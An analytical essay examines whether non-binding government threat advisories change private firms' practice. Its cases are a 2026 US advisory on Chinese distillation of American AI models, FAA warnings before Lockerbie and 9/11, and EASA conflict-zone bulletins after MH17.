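# Do non-binding government threat assessments change private developers' security and safety practice?

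## What these assessments are and how they could change practice

Governments regularly tell private firms how attackers are likely to strike them, or how other people could misuse their products, and recommend defences without requiring any. It is an open question whether this advice changes what firms do or only what they know. In September 2026, for example, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI warned American AI companies that Chinese competitors were training models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. The agencies recommended three countermeasures in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a non-binding joint advisory.

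### Advice, orders, standards and briefings

A threat assessment here means a government document that describes how an attack or misuse is happening or could happen. Advisories, alerts, bulletins and published results of government tests count if they do this. An assessment is non-binding when it carries no legal duty to act and no penalty for ignoring it. The addressee is the organisation whose practice the government hopes to change. Some addressees fly aircraft or run pipelines. Others are developers, which are private firms that build and supply a technology. The most relevant developers here are frontier AI companies.

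A government threat assessment can be strongly worded and still be non-binding. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said of the distillation advisory that "we strongly urge AI companies to take immediate steps", as MeriTalk reported in *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. A company that took no steps would have gone against his advice but would not have disobeyed an order.

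Assessments vary considerably in how specific they are. In a draft report of September 2023, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2023), a panel of outside experts, proposed reserving "warning" for expected imminent threats, "alert" for periods of increased threat without a definite time or target, and "guidance" for best practice in prevention and repair. Agencies tend to mix these categories. CISA's "Shields Up" campaign, which followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, combined notice of imminent threats with standing advice on patching and multi-factor authentication, according to The Record's *CISA panel pitches idea of a National Cybersecurity Alert System*. This makes the effect of each kind of message hard to isolate, because a firm that switched on multi-factor authentication that spring may have been responding to the urgent notice or finally acting on advice it had heard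 for years.

US aviation security rules provide for both advice and orders. Under section 1544.305 of the federal regulations, available online in the eCFR, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may issue an "information circular" to notify aircraft operators of a security concern. When it decides that a threat calls for additional measures, it issues a "security directive", a government order that operators must by law carry out. Operators must also acknowledge receipt, tell TSA how they have implemented the measures, and propose alternatives for its approval if they cannot implement them. The section attaches none of these reporting duties to a circular, although recipients of either document may share it only with people who have an operational need to know. TSA therefore collects a record of how operators responded to its orders, but there is no matching record for its advice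 unless someone asks the operators.

A government document labelled "binding" may be only advice to a private firm. US law, as published by govinfo, defines a "binding operational directive" as a "compulsory direction to an agency". Federal agencies must follow such a directive, but private firms can choose whether to adopt the defences it lists.

Technical standards set out good practice regardless of who the attacker is, whereas a threat assessment mainly describes the attacker. The distillation advisory includes elements of both. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, it maps the observed behaviour to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and points readers to complementary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many standards are voluntary too, but legislators can make them compulsory,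 as US law does with certain information-security standards for federal agencies.

Officials also brief firms in private, sometimes on the same threats. CISA holds monthly classified briefings for critical infrastructure companies, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body. Private briefings can still come late. One organisation outside the federal government told GAO that the FBI had briefed it about five months after identifying a threat. The CISA panel wanted a tiered system in which targeted firms would receive specific warnings of imminent threats before anyone else. Private briefings make the effect of published assessments harder to measure, because a firm that acts the week after a publication may be responding to something an official told it months earlier.

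### From publication to reduced risk

Between the publication of an assessment and any gain in safety lie five steps.

1. Receipt: the document reaches the addressee.
2. Uptake: having received it, someone there reads it and passes it to people who could act.
3. Decision: those people choose to act on it, to do something else, or to do nothing.
4. Implementation: the addressee puts the recommended measure, or an equivalent, into operation.
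5. Reduced risk: attacks or misuse become less likely or less harmful as a result.

Evidence that an assessment completed one step does not show that it completed the next, and agencies have mostly gathered evidence about the early steps. Assessments may not even reach the intended organisations. GAO reported in *Cyber Analysis and Warning* that the Department of Homeland Security released more than 5,200 cybersecurity alerts and information products in fiscal year 2011 but did not track whether organisations in every critical sector received them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2017) said the department's cyber centre may have lacked current contact details for some owners of the most critical assets. In a separate GAO review of the systems that control physical plant, agencies working with CISA said that CISA shared information ineffectively with infrastructure owners and operators.

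Attention to a warning is easier to measure than changes in practice. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2024) found that CISA had judged its communications by news articles, social media engagement, speaking engagements and website visitors, and suggested that it try to measure "uptake" as well. Approval is a better measure than attention, since people have to read a warning to like it. Several organisations told the CISA panel that they had found Shields Up valuable. But a security team can value a warning without changing anything, perhaps because the warning confirmed that its defences were already adequate.

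Surveys of recipients can also be unrepresentative because few people reply. For its 2017 report, GAO wrote to 2,792 people and organisations randomly chosen from more than 19,000 recipients of the cyber centre's products, and about 14 percent of those eligible replied. Those replies, at most about 400, plausibly came from the most attentive readers, and GAO cautioned against generalising from them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) credited a 2015 law with improving the flow of threat information between government and firms. It also noted that such sharing can enhance awareness, which is part of uptake and comes two steps before implementation.

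The CISA panel treated the "mere existence" of credible alerts with actionable information as a measure of effectiveness. By that definition, an alert system can be effective whatever recipients do with the alerts. In 2023, GAO had asked for a more demanding standard, outcome measures for eight federal threat-sharing initiatives. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, declined. According to HSToday, it said that the field had no validated outcome measures for information sharing and that developing them would probably take years. By December 2024, its officials described plans to include such measures in a later edition of the strategy, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

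The last step can fail even when an AI company installs every control the government recommended. According to the three agencies behind the distillation advisory, the companies extracting data switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and test the answers they get for signs of tampering. The provider could therefore lose nearly as much data as before.

### Four routes without legal force

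Most simply, an assessment may tell a firm something new. A government may have intelligence on an attacker's plans, or see a pattern across companies that no single company could see. It is doubtful how often governments have this advantage in cybersecurity. The CISA panel observed that US agencies cannot place sensors on domestic networks at scale and that private security firms hold much of the relevant data, so official knowledge often comes late and without context. The companies already knew about distillation, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese firms of it earlier in 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory could still have given them new detail about methods or culprits.

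An assessment can also raise the priority of a problem that a company already knows about. Security staff compete with other teams for money and engineers, and a public warning from three agencies is useful support in a budget meeting. The same document can help rivals act together by giving them a common description of the threat and official encouragement to share information. The agencies recommended such sharing to the AI companies because the campaigns spread their requests over several providers, so no single provider sees them all. A White House memo had already promised to share information on distillation and to support private coordination against it, though Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by the proposed actions. Earlier experience with such sharing is discouraging. Participation in a federal programme for the automatic exchange of threat data fell short of expectations, the CISA panel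 wrote, and security companies have little reason to hand competitors information that gives them an edge.

A public warning can also increase the legal and commercial risks of doing nothing. A firm that then suffers the predicted attack will find it harder to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it. An insurer can ask about the recommended defence before setting a premium, an auditor can add it to a checklist, and a large customer can put it in a contract. The CISA panel thought that the way auditors and companies determine "material weaknesses", serious failures of internal control, influences directors' behaviour more than any other factor, because directors act on such findings at once. It offered no measurements for this, and elsewhere in the same draft it named clear figures on business losses as the greatest single factor in getting directors engaged. The panel also urged CISA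 to define due diligence in cybersecurity and to study what stops shareholders from suing over weak programmes, which suggests that in 2023 firms that ignored advice did not yet reliably face legal costs.

Finally, firms may read an assessment as a signal that a rule will follow. A company that expects regulation can act early to spread the cost, or to persuade officials that regulation is unnecessary. US cyber policy in 2023 gave firms reason to expect rules. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *GAO Calls for Better Info-Sharing by ONCD and CISA After Cyberattacks* that some of the bodies GAO wanted to do more voluntary information sharing were otherwise moving toward regulation. The signal can also delay action, since a firm that expects a rule has reason to wait and see what it requires before buying anything.

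Information and priority could change a firm's practice even in a country with no liability law and no regulator. Legal cost and the expectation of a rule depend on courts and legislatures, so a firm that responds to them is responding to law as well as to the advice. The same advisory might achieve nothing where that law is weak.

### Two opposed expectations

On one view, good advice improves firms' security, and does so sooner than rules could. A firm that loses its designs, its customers' data or a week of operations loses money, so it has reason to protect itself without a statute. It lacks knowledge of who is likely to attack and how, which expert officials can supply in time to be useful. Rules take longer. Congress passed an incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, and CISA was still writing the regulations in September 2023. Attackers change their methods faster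 than that, and an agency can revise an advisory as soon as they do. Advice also lets each firm fit its defences to its own systems, whereas a uniform mandate would make some firms buy protection they do not need. The security chiefs whom the CISA panel consulted asked for urgent warnings they could act on, which suggests that they intend to use them. If this view is right, we would expect exposed firms to act soon after an assessment is published and to adopt the measures it names.

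The opposing view also starts from firms' self-interest. A firm weighs the cost of a defence against the losses it would itself bear. If a tenth of the damage would fall on the firm and the rest on strangers, it has reason to spend only up to a tenth of what the defence is worth to everyone. Economists call the damage to strangers an externality, and a better description of the threat does not change who bears it. A developer that delays a product to protect outsiders may also lose the market to one that does not. Where a firm's own interest does favour the defence, it already had every reason to look for the threat. On this view, firms follow only the advice they did not need, even though the public most needs them to act in other cases. The CISA panel drew a related lesson from terrorism alerts, which was that a system that asks firms to act against their efficiency or expose themselves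 to liability will depend on incentives and liability shields to get them to take part. The panel's lesson rests on the judgement of experienced people rather than on a trial.

Both views predict that a firm will act when it would be harmed itself, so such cases cannot decide between them. Distillation is largely such a case, since the American AI companies bear the loss. A threat to third parties is a better test, because a firm could ignore the warning and leave others to suffer. Even if the firm acts, however, a sceptic can reply that it would have done so anyway.

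### What would have happened anyway

That reply concerns the counterfactual, which is what the addressee would have done if the government had not published the assessment. In an invented example, 100 firms face a threat, the government publishes a warning, and six months later 70 of them have the recommended defence in place. If 55 would have had the defence by then anyway, because they had already ordered it or had watched a competitor suffer an attack, the warning accounts for only 15 of the 70.

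Nobody can observe the 55. An analyst might look instead at a second threat, one that the government never mentioned, and find that 30 of 100 similar firms adopted the matching defence over the same period. The warning now seems to have added 40 firms. Officials did not choose the first threat by lot, however. They warned about it because attackers were already active, and the same attacks were pushing firms to protect themselves. The comparison adds two quantities together:

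70 − 30 = (70 − 55) + (55 − 30) = 15 + 25

The 15 is the effect of the warning, and the 25 is a selection effect, a misleading difference that exists because the threats governments warn about already differ from the ones they don't warn about.

The comparison can also understate the effect. If officials warn only about dangers that firms neglect, perhaps only 20 of the 100 would have acted without a warning. The true effect is then 50, but the comparison with the second threat still gives 40. To estimate the effect correctly, an analyst has to learn how officials choose which threats to warn about, or find a case in which the choice of which firms got the warning was close to random.

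## Warnings to airlines before Lockerbie and September 2001

Airlines' responses to government warnings are unusually well documented for the periods before two disasters, the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 and the hijackings of 11 September 2001. After each, official investigators read confidential warnings and asked the recipients how they had responded. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated airline security in both periods, and TSA later took over that job.

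### Circulars and directives

By 2001 the FAA, like TSA today, issued both advisory information circulars and binding security directives that ordered temporary measures. It used circulars for threats that, in its view, did not call for extraordinary security procedures, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Report* (2004). An airline that received a circular could therefore infer that its existing measures were probably enough, because the FAA could have ordered new ones and had chosen not to. An airline could not infer this from a warning by an agency with no power to give orders.

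The FAA sent the circulars to the industry but not to the public. In April 2004 the National Security Archive (2004), a research group at George Washington University, requested five circulars issued between 22 June and 16 August 2001. TSA refused to release the texts and blacked out even document numbers and titles that the 9/11 Commission had already published in its report. This secrecy kept useful details from terrorists, but it also removed a source of pressure on the airlines, because passengers could not avoid an airline for ignoring a warning they had never seen.

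### The radio-cassette bomb

In the autumn of 1988, West German police arrested members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine – General Command, a militant group. In one member's car they found a Toshiba radio-cassette player rigged as a bomb with an air-pressure trigger. The FAA described the device in a security bulletin dated 17 November, about three weeks after the arrests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Assails FAA Warnings*. The FAA warned that the bomb "would be very difficult to detect via normal X-ray" and told US airlines to rigorously match every bag to a passenger on the plane. On 21 December a bomb in a radio-cassette player blew up Pan Am 103, killing 259 people on board and 11 on the ground.

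The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) found that, months before the bombing, Pan Am had stopped matching or searching "interline" bags, which arrive on another airline's flight, and had begun only X-raying them. The FAA's written regulation allowed an unaccompanied bag on board only if someone had physically searched it. Pan Am was therefore relying on the method that the November bulletin described as inadequate. Nobody knew whether flight 103 carried an extra interline bag when it left Frankfurt and then London, though records suggested that it might have.

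The commission found that relevant intelligence had reached the FAA promptly and that the FAA had passed it to US airlines immediately. The November bulletin named the device, the weakness in the usual check and the remedy. Representative Cardiss Collins, speaking for a House subcommittee, complained that the FAA's bulletins were "almost completely devoid of effective and specific instructions", as the Los Angeles Times reported. That may be true of many of them, but Pan Am did not change how it handled interline bags even after this specific warning, which suggests that vagueness is not the only reason firms ignore warnings.

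The Lockerbie case is an imperfect test of advice because the FAA was largely telling airlines to follow a rule that already bound them. Pan Am officials claimed that the FAA's director of aviation security had given them verbal permission to use X-rays instead, which he denied. The FAA later proposed $630,000 in fines against Pan Am for other violations but did not cite it for the substitution. Whether or not the director gave permission, the rule was weaker in practice than on paper. Obeying the rule might not have saved the plane. In May 1990 criminal investigators still did not know exactly how the bomb got aboard, and the commission declined to say that any particular procedure would have stopped it.

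Pan Am's conduct after the bombing is harder to excuse. FAA inspectors had visited Frankfurt in October 1988, and one wrote that "the tenuous threads of luck" were helping to hold the airline's security operation together. In May 1989, five months after the bombing, inspectors rated the operations of the four other US airlines there "good" and Pan Am's "totally unsatisfactory". The FAA issued its bulletins to US carriers in general, so Pan Am's lower rating probably had more to do with its management than with what it had been told. However, the inspectors were grading security as a whole, and there seems to be no record of how the other four airlines responded to the November bulletin. Many of the problems at Pan Am remained in August. In September, the head of the FAA met Pan Am's chief executive in private. That evening a team of senior managers flew to Frankfurt with FAA inspectors, and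 within a week the airline had corrected every violation. At the next regular inspection, the FAA rated Frankfurt a model station.

Pan Am could evidently fix its security quickly once its chief executive made it a priority. A specific warning, a written rule, 270 deaths and a fine had not brought that about in nine months. In 1992 a federal jury in New York found Pan Am liable for wilful misconduct, which lifted the treaty limit on damages to the victims' families. The airline had already gone out of business, so the verdict could only have made other airlines more careful about security.

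The government responded to Lockerbie mainly with rules. The FAA began requiring that every bag on an international flight belong to someone on board. In its *Aviation Security Improvement Act* (1990), Congress cited the commission's finding that existing security systems did not adequately protect passengers. Rules were not enough either. The Los Angeles Times' *Airline Security Still Lax, GAO Charges* reported that, a year after the bombing, congressional auditors still found "fundamental deficiencies" in US airlines' security and blamed the FAA for failing to set adequate training standards.

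### The warnings of 2001

In an April 2000 circular that was still in force when 2001 began, the FAA told airlines and airports that the prospect of terrorist hijacking had increased. It did not rule out a domestic attack but judged one abroad more likely, because hijackers inside the United States would have less support and would have to refuel to reach a safe haven. This reasoning made sense for hijackers who wanted to land somewhere and bargain for the release of prisoners.

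In the spring of 2001 the FAA also distributed a CD-ROM presentation that raised the possibility of suicide hijacking. It went to airlines and airports, including the three airports from which the hijacked flights would depart. In its briefings to airports that spring, the FAA remarked that a domestic flight "would probably be preferable" for this purpose. But in the presentation it added that "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". This reassurance was honest, as the 9/11 Commission's staff found no evidence that the FAA had intelligence of such a plot. Even so, it would have given an airline that studied the material closely an official reason not to spend money guarding against a danger the material described accurately.

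Reports of an imminent al Qaeda attack multiplied from May 2001 onwards. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, reports of a possible hostage plot led the FAA to issue a circular about a hijacking to free terrorists in American prisons. On 5 July, White House officials briefed several domestic agencies, including the FAA, on the threat. Attendees recalled being told not to pass the information on, and took this to mean that they could brief their superiors but not send advisories to the field. One official, however, remembered the instruction as "do what you can", within the limits of classification. The next FAA circular, a week later, updated an old advisory about surface-to-air missiles.

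On 31 July the FAA alerted airlines to possible near-term attacks, "particularly on the Arabian Peninsula and/or Israel". It said that some active groups trained for hijackings and that it had no credible information about specific plans against US aviation. It encouraged airlines "to exercise prudence and demonstrate a high degree of alertness". A circular of 16 August covered hijacking again and warned about weapons disguised as everyday objects. Investigators later found a knife concealed in a cigarette lighter at the United flight 93 crash site.

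The 9/11 Commission staff counted everything the FAA had sent the industry that year before the attacks:

| Type of message | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Information circulars | 16 | Mostly threats abroad; a few on missiles, disguised weapons and an earlier plot against Los Angeles airport |
| Security directives | 7 | Included Cuba charter flights, police identification, names for the no-fly list, and flights carrying the author Salman Rushdie |
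| Special briefings to airlines, from 1 May | 27 | Threats abroad; two covered hijacking and none covered aircraft as weapons |

(The staff's breakdown of the circulars by subject adds up to 17, so they may have counted one twice.) None of the directives issued that summer tightened general procedures at checkpoints or aboard aircraft.

The warnings also led to little. *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, an earlier 9/11 Commission staff statement, reported no major increase in anti-hijacking measures that spring or summer, apart from general advice that the industry should be "more vigilant and cautious". This finding covers the aviation system as a whole. The evidence on individual airlines is thinner and mostly concerns the two whose planes the terrorists hijacked.

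The security directors at American and United both told the 9/11 Commission staff that they knew the summer of 2001 was a time of high threat, but the senior executives in charge of operations did not know. Several veteran pilots contacted the Commission to say that they had not been told either, and should have been. The people who ran the flights therefore never had the chance to decide whether to respond. The FAA had a similar problem, as its deputy administrator said he had been basically unaware of the threat from Osama bin Laden.

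### Was there anything to act on?

An operations executive who read the July circular would have found a call for alertness but no specific measures, and an emphasis on a region thousands of miles from the airline's domestic network. Existing procedures gave alert employees little guidance on what to do. Airlines' FAA-approved checkpoint manuals generally let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches. Flight crews followed the "Common Strategy", a doctrine of getting the plane safely on the ground rather than overpowering hijackers. An airline could have banned small knives or told pilots about the threat, but it would have had to work out for itself that these were the right precautions.

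Airlines could reasonably reply that they had received no specific warning. The president of their trade association also testified that screening before the September 2001 attacks "was not designed to detect or prohibit these types of small items", referring to weapons like those the hijackers used. A former head of the association said the greatest single failure before the attacks was the FBI's lack of a unit devoted to aviation security.

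These replies are only partly convincing, because the airlines had helped to design that system. They had successfully opposed an FAA attempt to require checkpoints to detect weapons, and kept a looser standard that required them only to "prevent or deter" people from carrying weapons. Their manual also let screeners confiscate a short knife if it looked menacing. One airline official who oversaw checkpoints said of this discretion that "it didn't work that way". An airline that wanted to be more alert in August 2001 could at least have started by using this discretion.

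The FAA said in its defence that it had no specific intelligence either. Its top security official, Mike Canavan, testified that "we really had no credible or actionable intelligence" about what was coming. The agency's head, Jane Garvey, told the Commission that on 10 September aviation security had been "responsive to the assessed threat". She argued that anyone can imagine an attack, but it is hard to decide where to put limited resources when the future is so uncertain. This is a serious argument, since protecting against every imaginable attack would be ruinously expensive.

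The 9/11 Commission staff criticised the standard of proof behind that defence. FAA policymakers wanted an actual incident or "specific and credible" evidence of an "actionable" threat before urgently strengthening security, although the agency's own intelligence officials said such evidence was rare. A regulator with that standard will usually act too late against a new kind of attack. The FAA also knew about relevant weaknesses without new intelligence. In 1994 it listed short knives among the vulnerabilities hijackers could exploit, a year after rejecting a ban on knives because small blades were hard to detect and the extra alarms would have slowed the queues.

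### Warning fatigue

A different explanation is that people in the industry had warning fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alerts after many have passed without an attack. The best evidence for it here is that US airports and airlines had been at a raised alert level since 1996. The FAA defined this level to mean that a capable group was likely to attack American targets or that civil unrest threatened aviation. The Commission's staff compared it to a permanent "Code Yellow" in one document and a permanent "code orange" in another, using the colours of the later public warning scale. The level had not changed for five years, so nobody could tell from it that the summer of 2001 was more dangerous than the one before.

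False alarms could also have made recipients take warnings less seriously. In December 1988 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt within two weeks. The FAA issued a bulletin four days later. Finnish police quickly judged the call unreliable, and the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism found no evidence connecting it to the bombing of Pan Am 103. The November bulletin proved more relevant to the bombing, even though it gave only a method and this one gave an airline, a route and a deadline. Security staff with experience of such calls would have had good reason to discount them.

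The evidence for warning fatigue in 2001 is weak. Sixteen circulars in about eight months is two a month, which one person can easily read. The security directors at American and United had noticed that the threat was high, so they were unlikely to have been ignoring the warnings. Complacency seems a better explanation. No terrorist had hijacked or bombed an American airliner for over a decade, and many officials took this as proof that checkpoints worked. The security director of one major airline summarised the attitude to screening as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". People who think this way would probably have changed nothing even if the July circular had been their first. Researchers would need to compare airlines that received many warnings with similar airlines that received few to separate fatigue from complacency, which is impossible when the FAA sends the same circulars to all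 of them.

### Would orders have worked?

The FAA could have ordered airlines to search passengers more thoroughly in the summer of 2001, but it sent them advisory circulars instead. The failure of those circulars is evidence that vague warnings achieve little, but it does not show that a directive would have stopped the hijackers, because nobody issued one against this threat.

The FAA did issue directives when it had better information. In 1999 it responded to a hijacking threat from bin Laden by ordering stronger defences at New York City's airports, and it let the directive expire a few weeks later when it no longer thought the threat credible. Comparing airlines' responses to circulars and directives is therefore misleading. The FAA tended to reserve directives for threats it understood well enough to specify a countermeasure, so any better response to them might be due to the better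 information rather than the legal force. An FAA panel existed to advise on when to order new measures, but TSA could not find records of any panel meetings about the threat that summer, so it is unclear whether anyone at the FAA proposed a directive.

An order based on a mistaken view of the threat would also have been of limited use. In 1997 the FAA directed airlines to adopt a computer system that picked out passengers who might be dangerous. On 11 September the system picked out 10 of the 19 hijackers. TSA later rescored all 19 at the Commission's request and concluded that the airlines had applied the formula correctly. But because the FAA was worried about bombs in luggage, the airlines were required only to screen these passengers' checked bags further. The hijackers carried their weapons on their bodies or in their hand luggage, so the extra screening did nothing to stop the attack.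 Garvey told a Senate committee soon afterwards that all of the FAA's directives and recommendations had been "geared toward explosives", so a directive in July 2001 might well have required more measures against bombs.

The FAA also could not count on airlines to comply. FAA security officials told the staff that airlines often ignored the requirement to search carry-on bags continuously and at random. Cathal Flynn, who ran FAA security in the 1990s, testified that by 1995 the agency had concluded that it could not maintain adequate security through temporary emergency measures and needed to raise the permanent baseline. Raising it was slow and expensive. In 1996 Congress told the FAA to write rules for certifying the companies that screened passengers, and five years later the rules were still unfinished, mainly because of concerns about cost.

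Both inquiries also followed disasters, so they could only find warnings that had failed to prevent one. If an airline had heeded a bulletin and deterred a bomber, no commission would have investigated, and few people outside the industry would have known about the warning, because the FAA kept its warnings confidential.

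## Advice to airlines on flying over conflict zones

Little is known about how most airlines responded to the FAA's confidential circulars. Their responses to advice about dangerous airspace are easier to check, because airliners broadcast their positions by radio and anyone with the recordings can see which routes they took. The European Union set up a joint system for giving such advice after a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board.

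### What airlines knew before MH17

From late April 2014, the Ukrainian armed forces lost helicopters and aeroplanes to enemy fire more and more often over eastern Ukraine. Airlines received very little official advice about this, according to *MH17 Crash*, the Dutch Safety Board's summary of the official investigation. Before the fighting in the east began, the United States had issued a general warning about Ukrainian airspace, and Crimea in particular. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, issued a notice about Crimea in early April. After the fighting began, no state explicitly warned its airlines about the airspace above it, as far as the Board could establish. Diplomats and intelligence services followed the war for its military and geopolitical importance, and none of them connected it with the airliners passing overhead.

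Ukraine came closest to giving a warning. After it lost a military transport plane on 14 July, Ukrainian officials reported that the plane had been flying above 6 kilometres and that the attackers had used a more powerful weapon than before. The weapons they suspected could also reach an airliner at cruising altitude, but the officials did not recognise this risk. In June they had closed the lower airspace to civil flights so that military aircraft could fly higher, out of reach of fire from the ground. By 14 July they had raised the minimum height for civil flights to about 9.7 kilometres, and MH17 was flying legally above that, at about 10.1 kilometres.

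Between 14 and 17 July 2014, 61 operators from 32 countries flew through the airspace over eastern Ukraine, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash*. On the day of the crash, 160 airliners crossed it before Ukraine closed it. One operator had stopped flying over Ukraine in March because of the growing unrest, but the Board found no others that had changed their routes for safety reasons. Malaysia Airlines had not separately assessed the risk of flying over the area, and ICAO's rules did not require it to.

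Airlines mostly kept flying when the facts were public but no government had explained what they meant for civil aircraft. Airlines had strong reason to avoid losing a plane, so they probably kept flying because they didn't understand the risk, and a government warning should help most in that situation. This doesn't show that a warning would have worked, and airlines also had only three days to react to news of the more powerful weapon.

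### What airlines said they had changed

The Board made eleven recommendations in 2015 and began checking in 2018 whether anyone had followed them. Its follow-up study, the Dutch Safety Board's *Flying over conflict zones* (2019), drew on documents, about 26 interviews and two surveys. The Board asked accident investigators in 23 other countries to pass the surveys to their aviation authorities and airlines. Twelve authorities and 36 airlines replied, from 18 countries. The airlines reported considerable changes since MH17:

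| Change reported | Airlines, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks of routes over conflict areas more explicitly | 31 |
| Took steps to get better information | 28 |
| Changed their process for assessing conflict zones | 26 |
| Have more information | 25 |
| Have better information | 20 |
| Began using commercial risk advisers | 7 |

Of the ten airlines that had not changed their process, four said it was already good enough, and the other six gave no clear reason. Several airlines told interviewers that they were now quicker to avoid an area, or to fly higher over it, unless they had conclusive evidence that it was safe.

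These answers describe how airlines make decisions, and the Board did not check them against records of where the airlines flew. At least five airlines must have said their assessments had become more explicit without saying they had changed the process, so respondents may have understood the questions loosely. The sample is also small compared with the membership of IATA, the airlines' global trade association, which had about 290 members. As with GAO's survey of alert recipients, the airlines that replied were probably the most conscientious.

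If the changes were real, new national laws do not explain most of them. Only one of the twelve states said it had changed its regulations on how airlines assess these routes, although four had changed their working methods or their arrangements with airlines. But airlines were under other pressures. IATA had added armed conflict to the guidance for the safety audits its members must undergo, and ICAO was preparing a standard that would require airlines to assess the risks of flying over conflict zones. Every airline had also seen from MH17 what could happen, regardless of the Board's recommendations.

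The Board addressed only one recommendation specifically to airlines. It asked them to account publicly for their choice of routes at least once a year. Most published little or nothing, citing the confidentiality of threat information, possible commercial harm, legal liability if a flight took a different route, and a wish not to worry passengers. IATA said it would not press them to do it. After the same disaster and advice from the same investigators, airlines were far more willing to improve their private assessments than to let outsiders judge the results. A sceptic about voluntary advice would expect this, because better assessments protect an airline's own aircraft, while explaining its routes publicly mainly exposes it to criticism.

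The Board also warned in 2019 that the new arrangements for sharing information suited long wars better than sudden escalations. Eleven months later, on 8 January 2020, a surface-to-air missile destroyed flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board (Dutch Safety Board, *Safe flight routes*). Iran had kept its airspace open despite an escalating conflict with the United States. The Board concluded that airlines "cannot assume that open airspace over a conflict zone is safe", FlightGlobal reported. By 2021 it was also calling for a law to prevent flights over conflict zones, according to NL Times' *Law preventing flights over conflict zones needed* (2021). In 2014 the Dutch government had no legal power to stop even Dutch airlines from flying over eastern Ukraine.

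### How the European bulletins work

In April 2015, ICAO opened an online collection of governments' warnings. Some member states objected to countries publishing information about one another's airspace, so ICAO gave the state concerned 72 hours to respond before publishing anything. The European High Level Task Force on Conflict Zones (2016) reported that new information took eight to ten days to appear, and proposed a faster European system. ICAO closed its collection at the end of 2017.

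The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now publishes Conflict Zone Information Bulletins, using a process described in its *Information on Conflict Zones*. A risk assessment group chaired by the European Commission meets every quarter, or sooner in an emergency. Airlines and their associations contribute information before each meeting, where member states share confidential intelligence and try to agree on a level of risk. If they rate the risk as high, EASA drafts a bulletin, consults the member states and gets the Commission's agreement before publishing it. Under the task force's original design, member states and airline representatives had two working days to comment on a draft, and EASA could publish the facts about a sudden threat before governments had agreed on how serious it was.

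EASA has no power to ban flights, so its bulletins are advisory. Under Article 88 of the EU's basic aviation regulation, Regulation 2018/1139, its task is to make recommendations and share information about conflict zones. A state can close its own airspace, and some governments can also forbid their airlines to enter another country's, including those of Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to NL Times. The FAA's airspace restrictions bind American airlines and also apply to foreign airlines that share flight codes with them, as the Dutch Safety Board noted in 2019.

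The task force drew up standard wording for the bulletins. In one version, EASA "recommends to operators that aircraft do not enter" a named country's airspace, then asks operators to take this into account in their own risk assessments. An airline that reads the bulletin, reassesses the route and decides to fly anyway has rejected the recommendation but taken it into account, as EASA asked. Flight tracks would show only that its aircraft entered the airspace.

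Airlines contribute to the assessments behind the bulletins, and any test of the bulletins' effect has to account for this. If several large airlines have already left an area and tell the group why, EASA may publish a bulletin recommending what they are already doing. Those airlines would comply with the bulletin on the day of publication, but it would not have caused them to leave.

### A bulletin on airspace that EU airlines had already left

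In January 2025 EASA advised airlines not to fly at any altitude over Russia west of longitude 60° East, a line that runs roughly along the Urals. The bulletin, reported on 14 January in Transport Journal's *Easa safety guidance for Russian airspace* (2025), broadened a recommendation that EASA had been revising since 2022. EASA acknowledged in *EU Aviation Safety Agency updates safety guidance on Russian Airspace* that no EU airline was flying to, from or over Russia at the time. Russia had closed its airspace to EU airlines in February 2022, after the EU barred Russian airlines from its own. They were therefore already complying fully when EASA issued the bulletin, so it did not cause their compliance.

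EASA's recommendation on Russian airspace could have changed the behaviour of airlines from other countries, some of which were still flying there. EASA addresses its bulletins to foreign airlines that it has authorised, but only for their flights into, within or out of the EU. For example, the recommendation covers an authorised Asian airline's flights to Frankfurt but not its flights to London, because the United Kingdom has left EASA. Flights to either city may cross western Russia, where they face the same danger from missiles.

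Researchers can compare how an airline treated its Frankfurt and London flights after EASA's January 2025 bulletin. If it rerouted only the Frankfurt flights, it was probably trying to stay on good terms with EASA, which authorises its European business. If it rerouted both, it may have believed EASA's warning, or it may have reacted to other news that month. If it rerouted neither, the bulletin had no visible effect on its routes. EASA said only that "a number of" foreign carriers were still flying through the affected airspace when it issued the bulletin, which does not show how they responded.

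### A bulletin in the middle of a war

On 28 February 2026 EASA issued a bulletin covering eleven Middle Eastern states: Bahrain, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. By the 18 March revision (Airways, 2026), EASA was advising airlines to avoid this airspace at all altitudes, with one exception. They could fly over parts of Saudi Arabia and Oman south of a line through four named navigation points if they stayed at or above flight level 320 (about 9.7 kilometres) and kept their risk assessments up to date. Ukraine had the same minimum for civil flights on the day of the MH17 crash. EASA, though, had at least considered the threat to airliners. It judged that Iranian attacks on Saudi Arabia had mainly hit the east, and that the limited military activity in Oman was mostly at low and medium altitudes.

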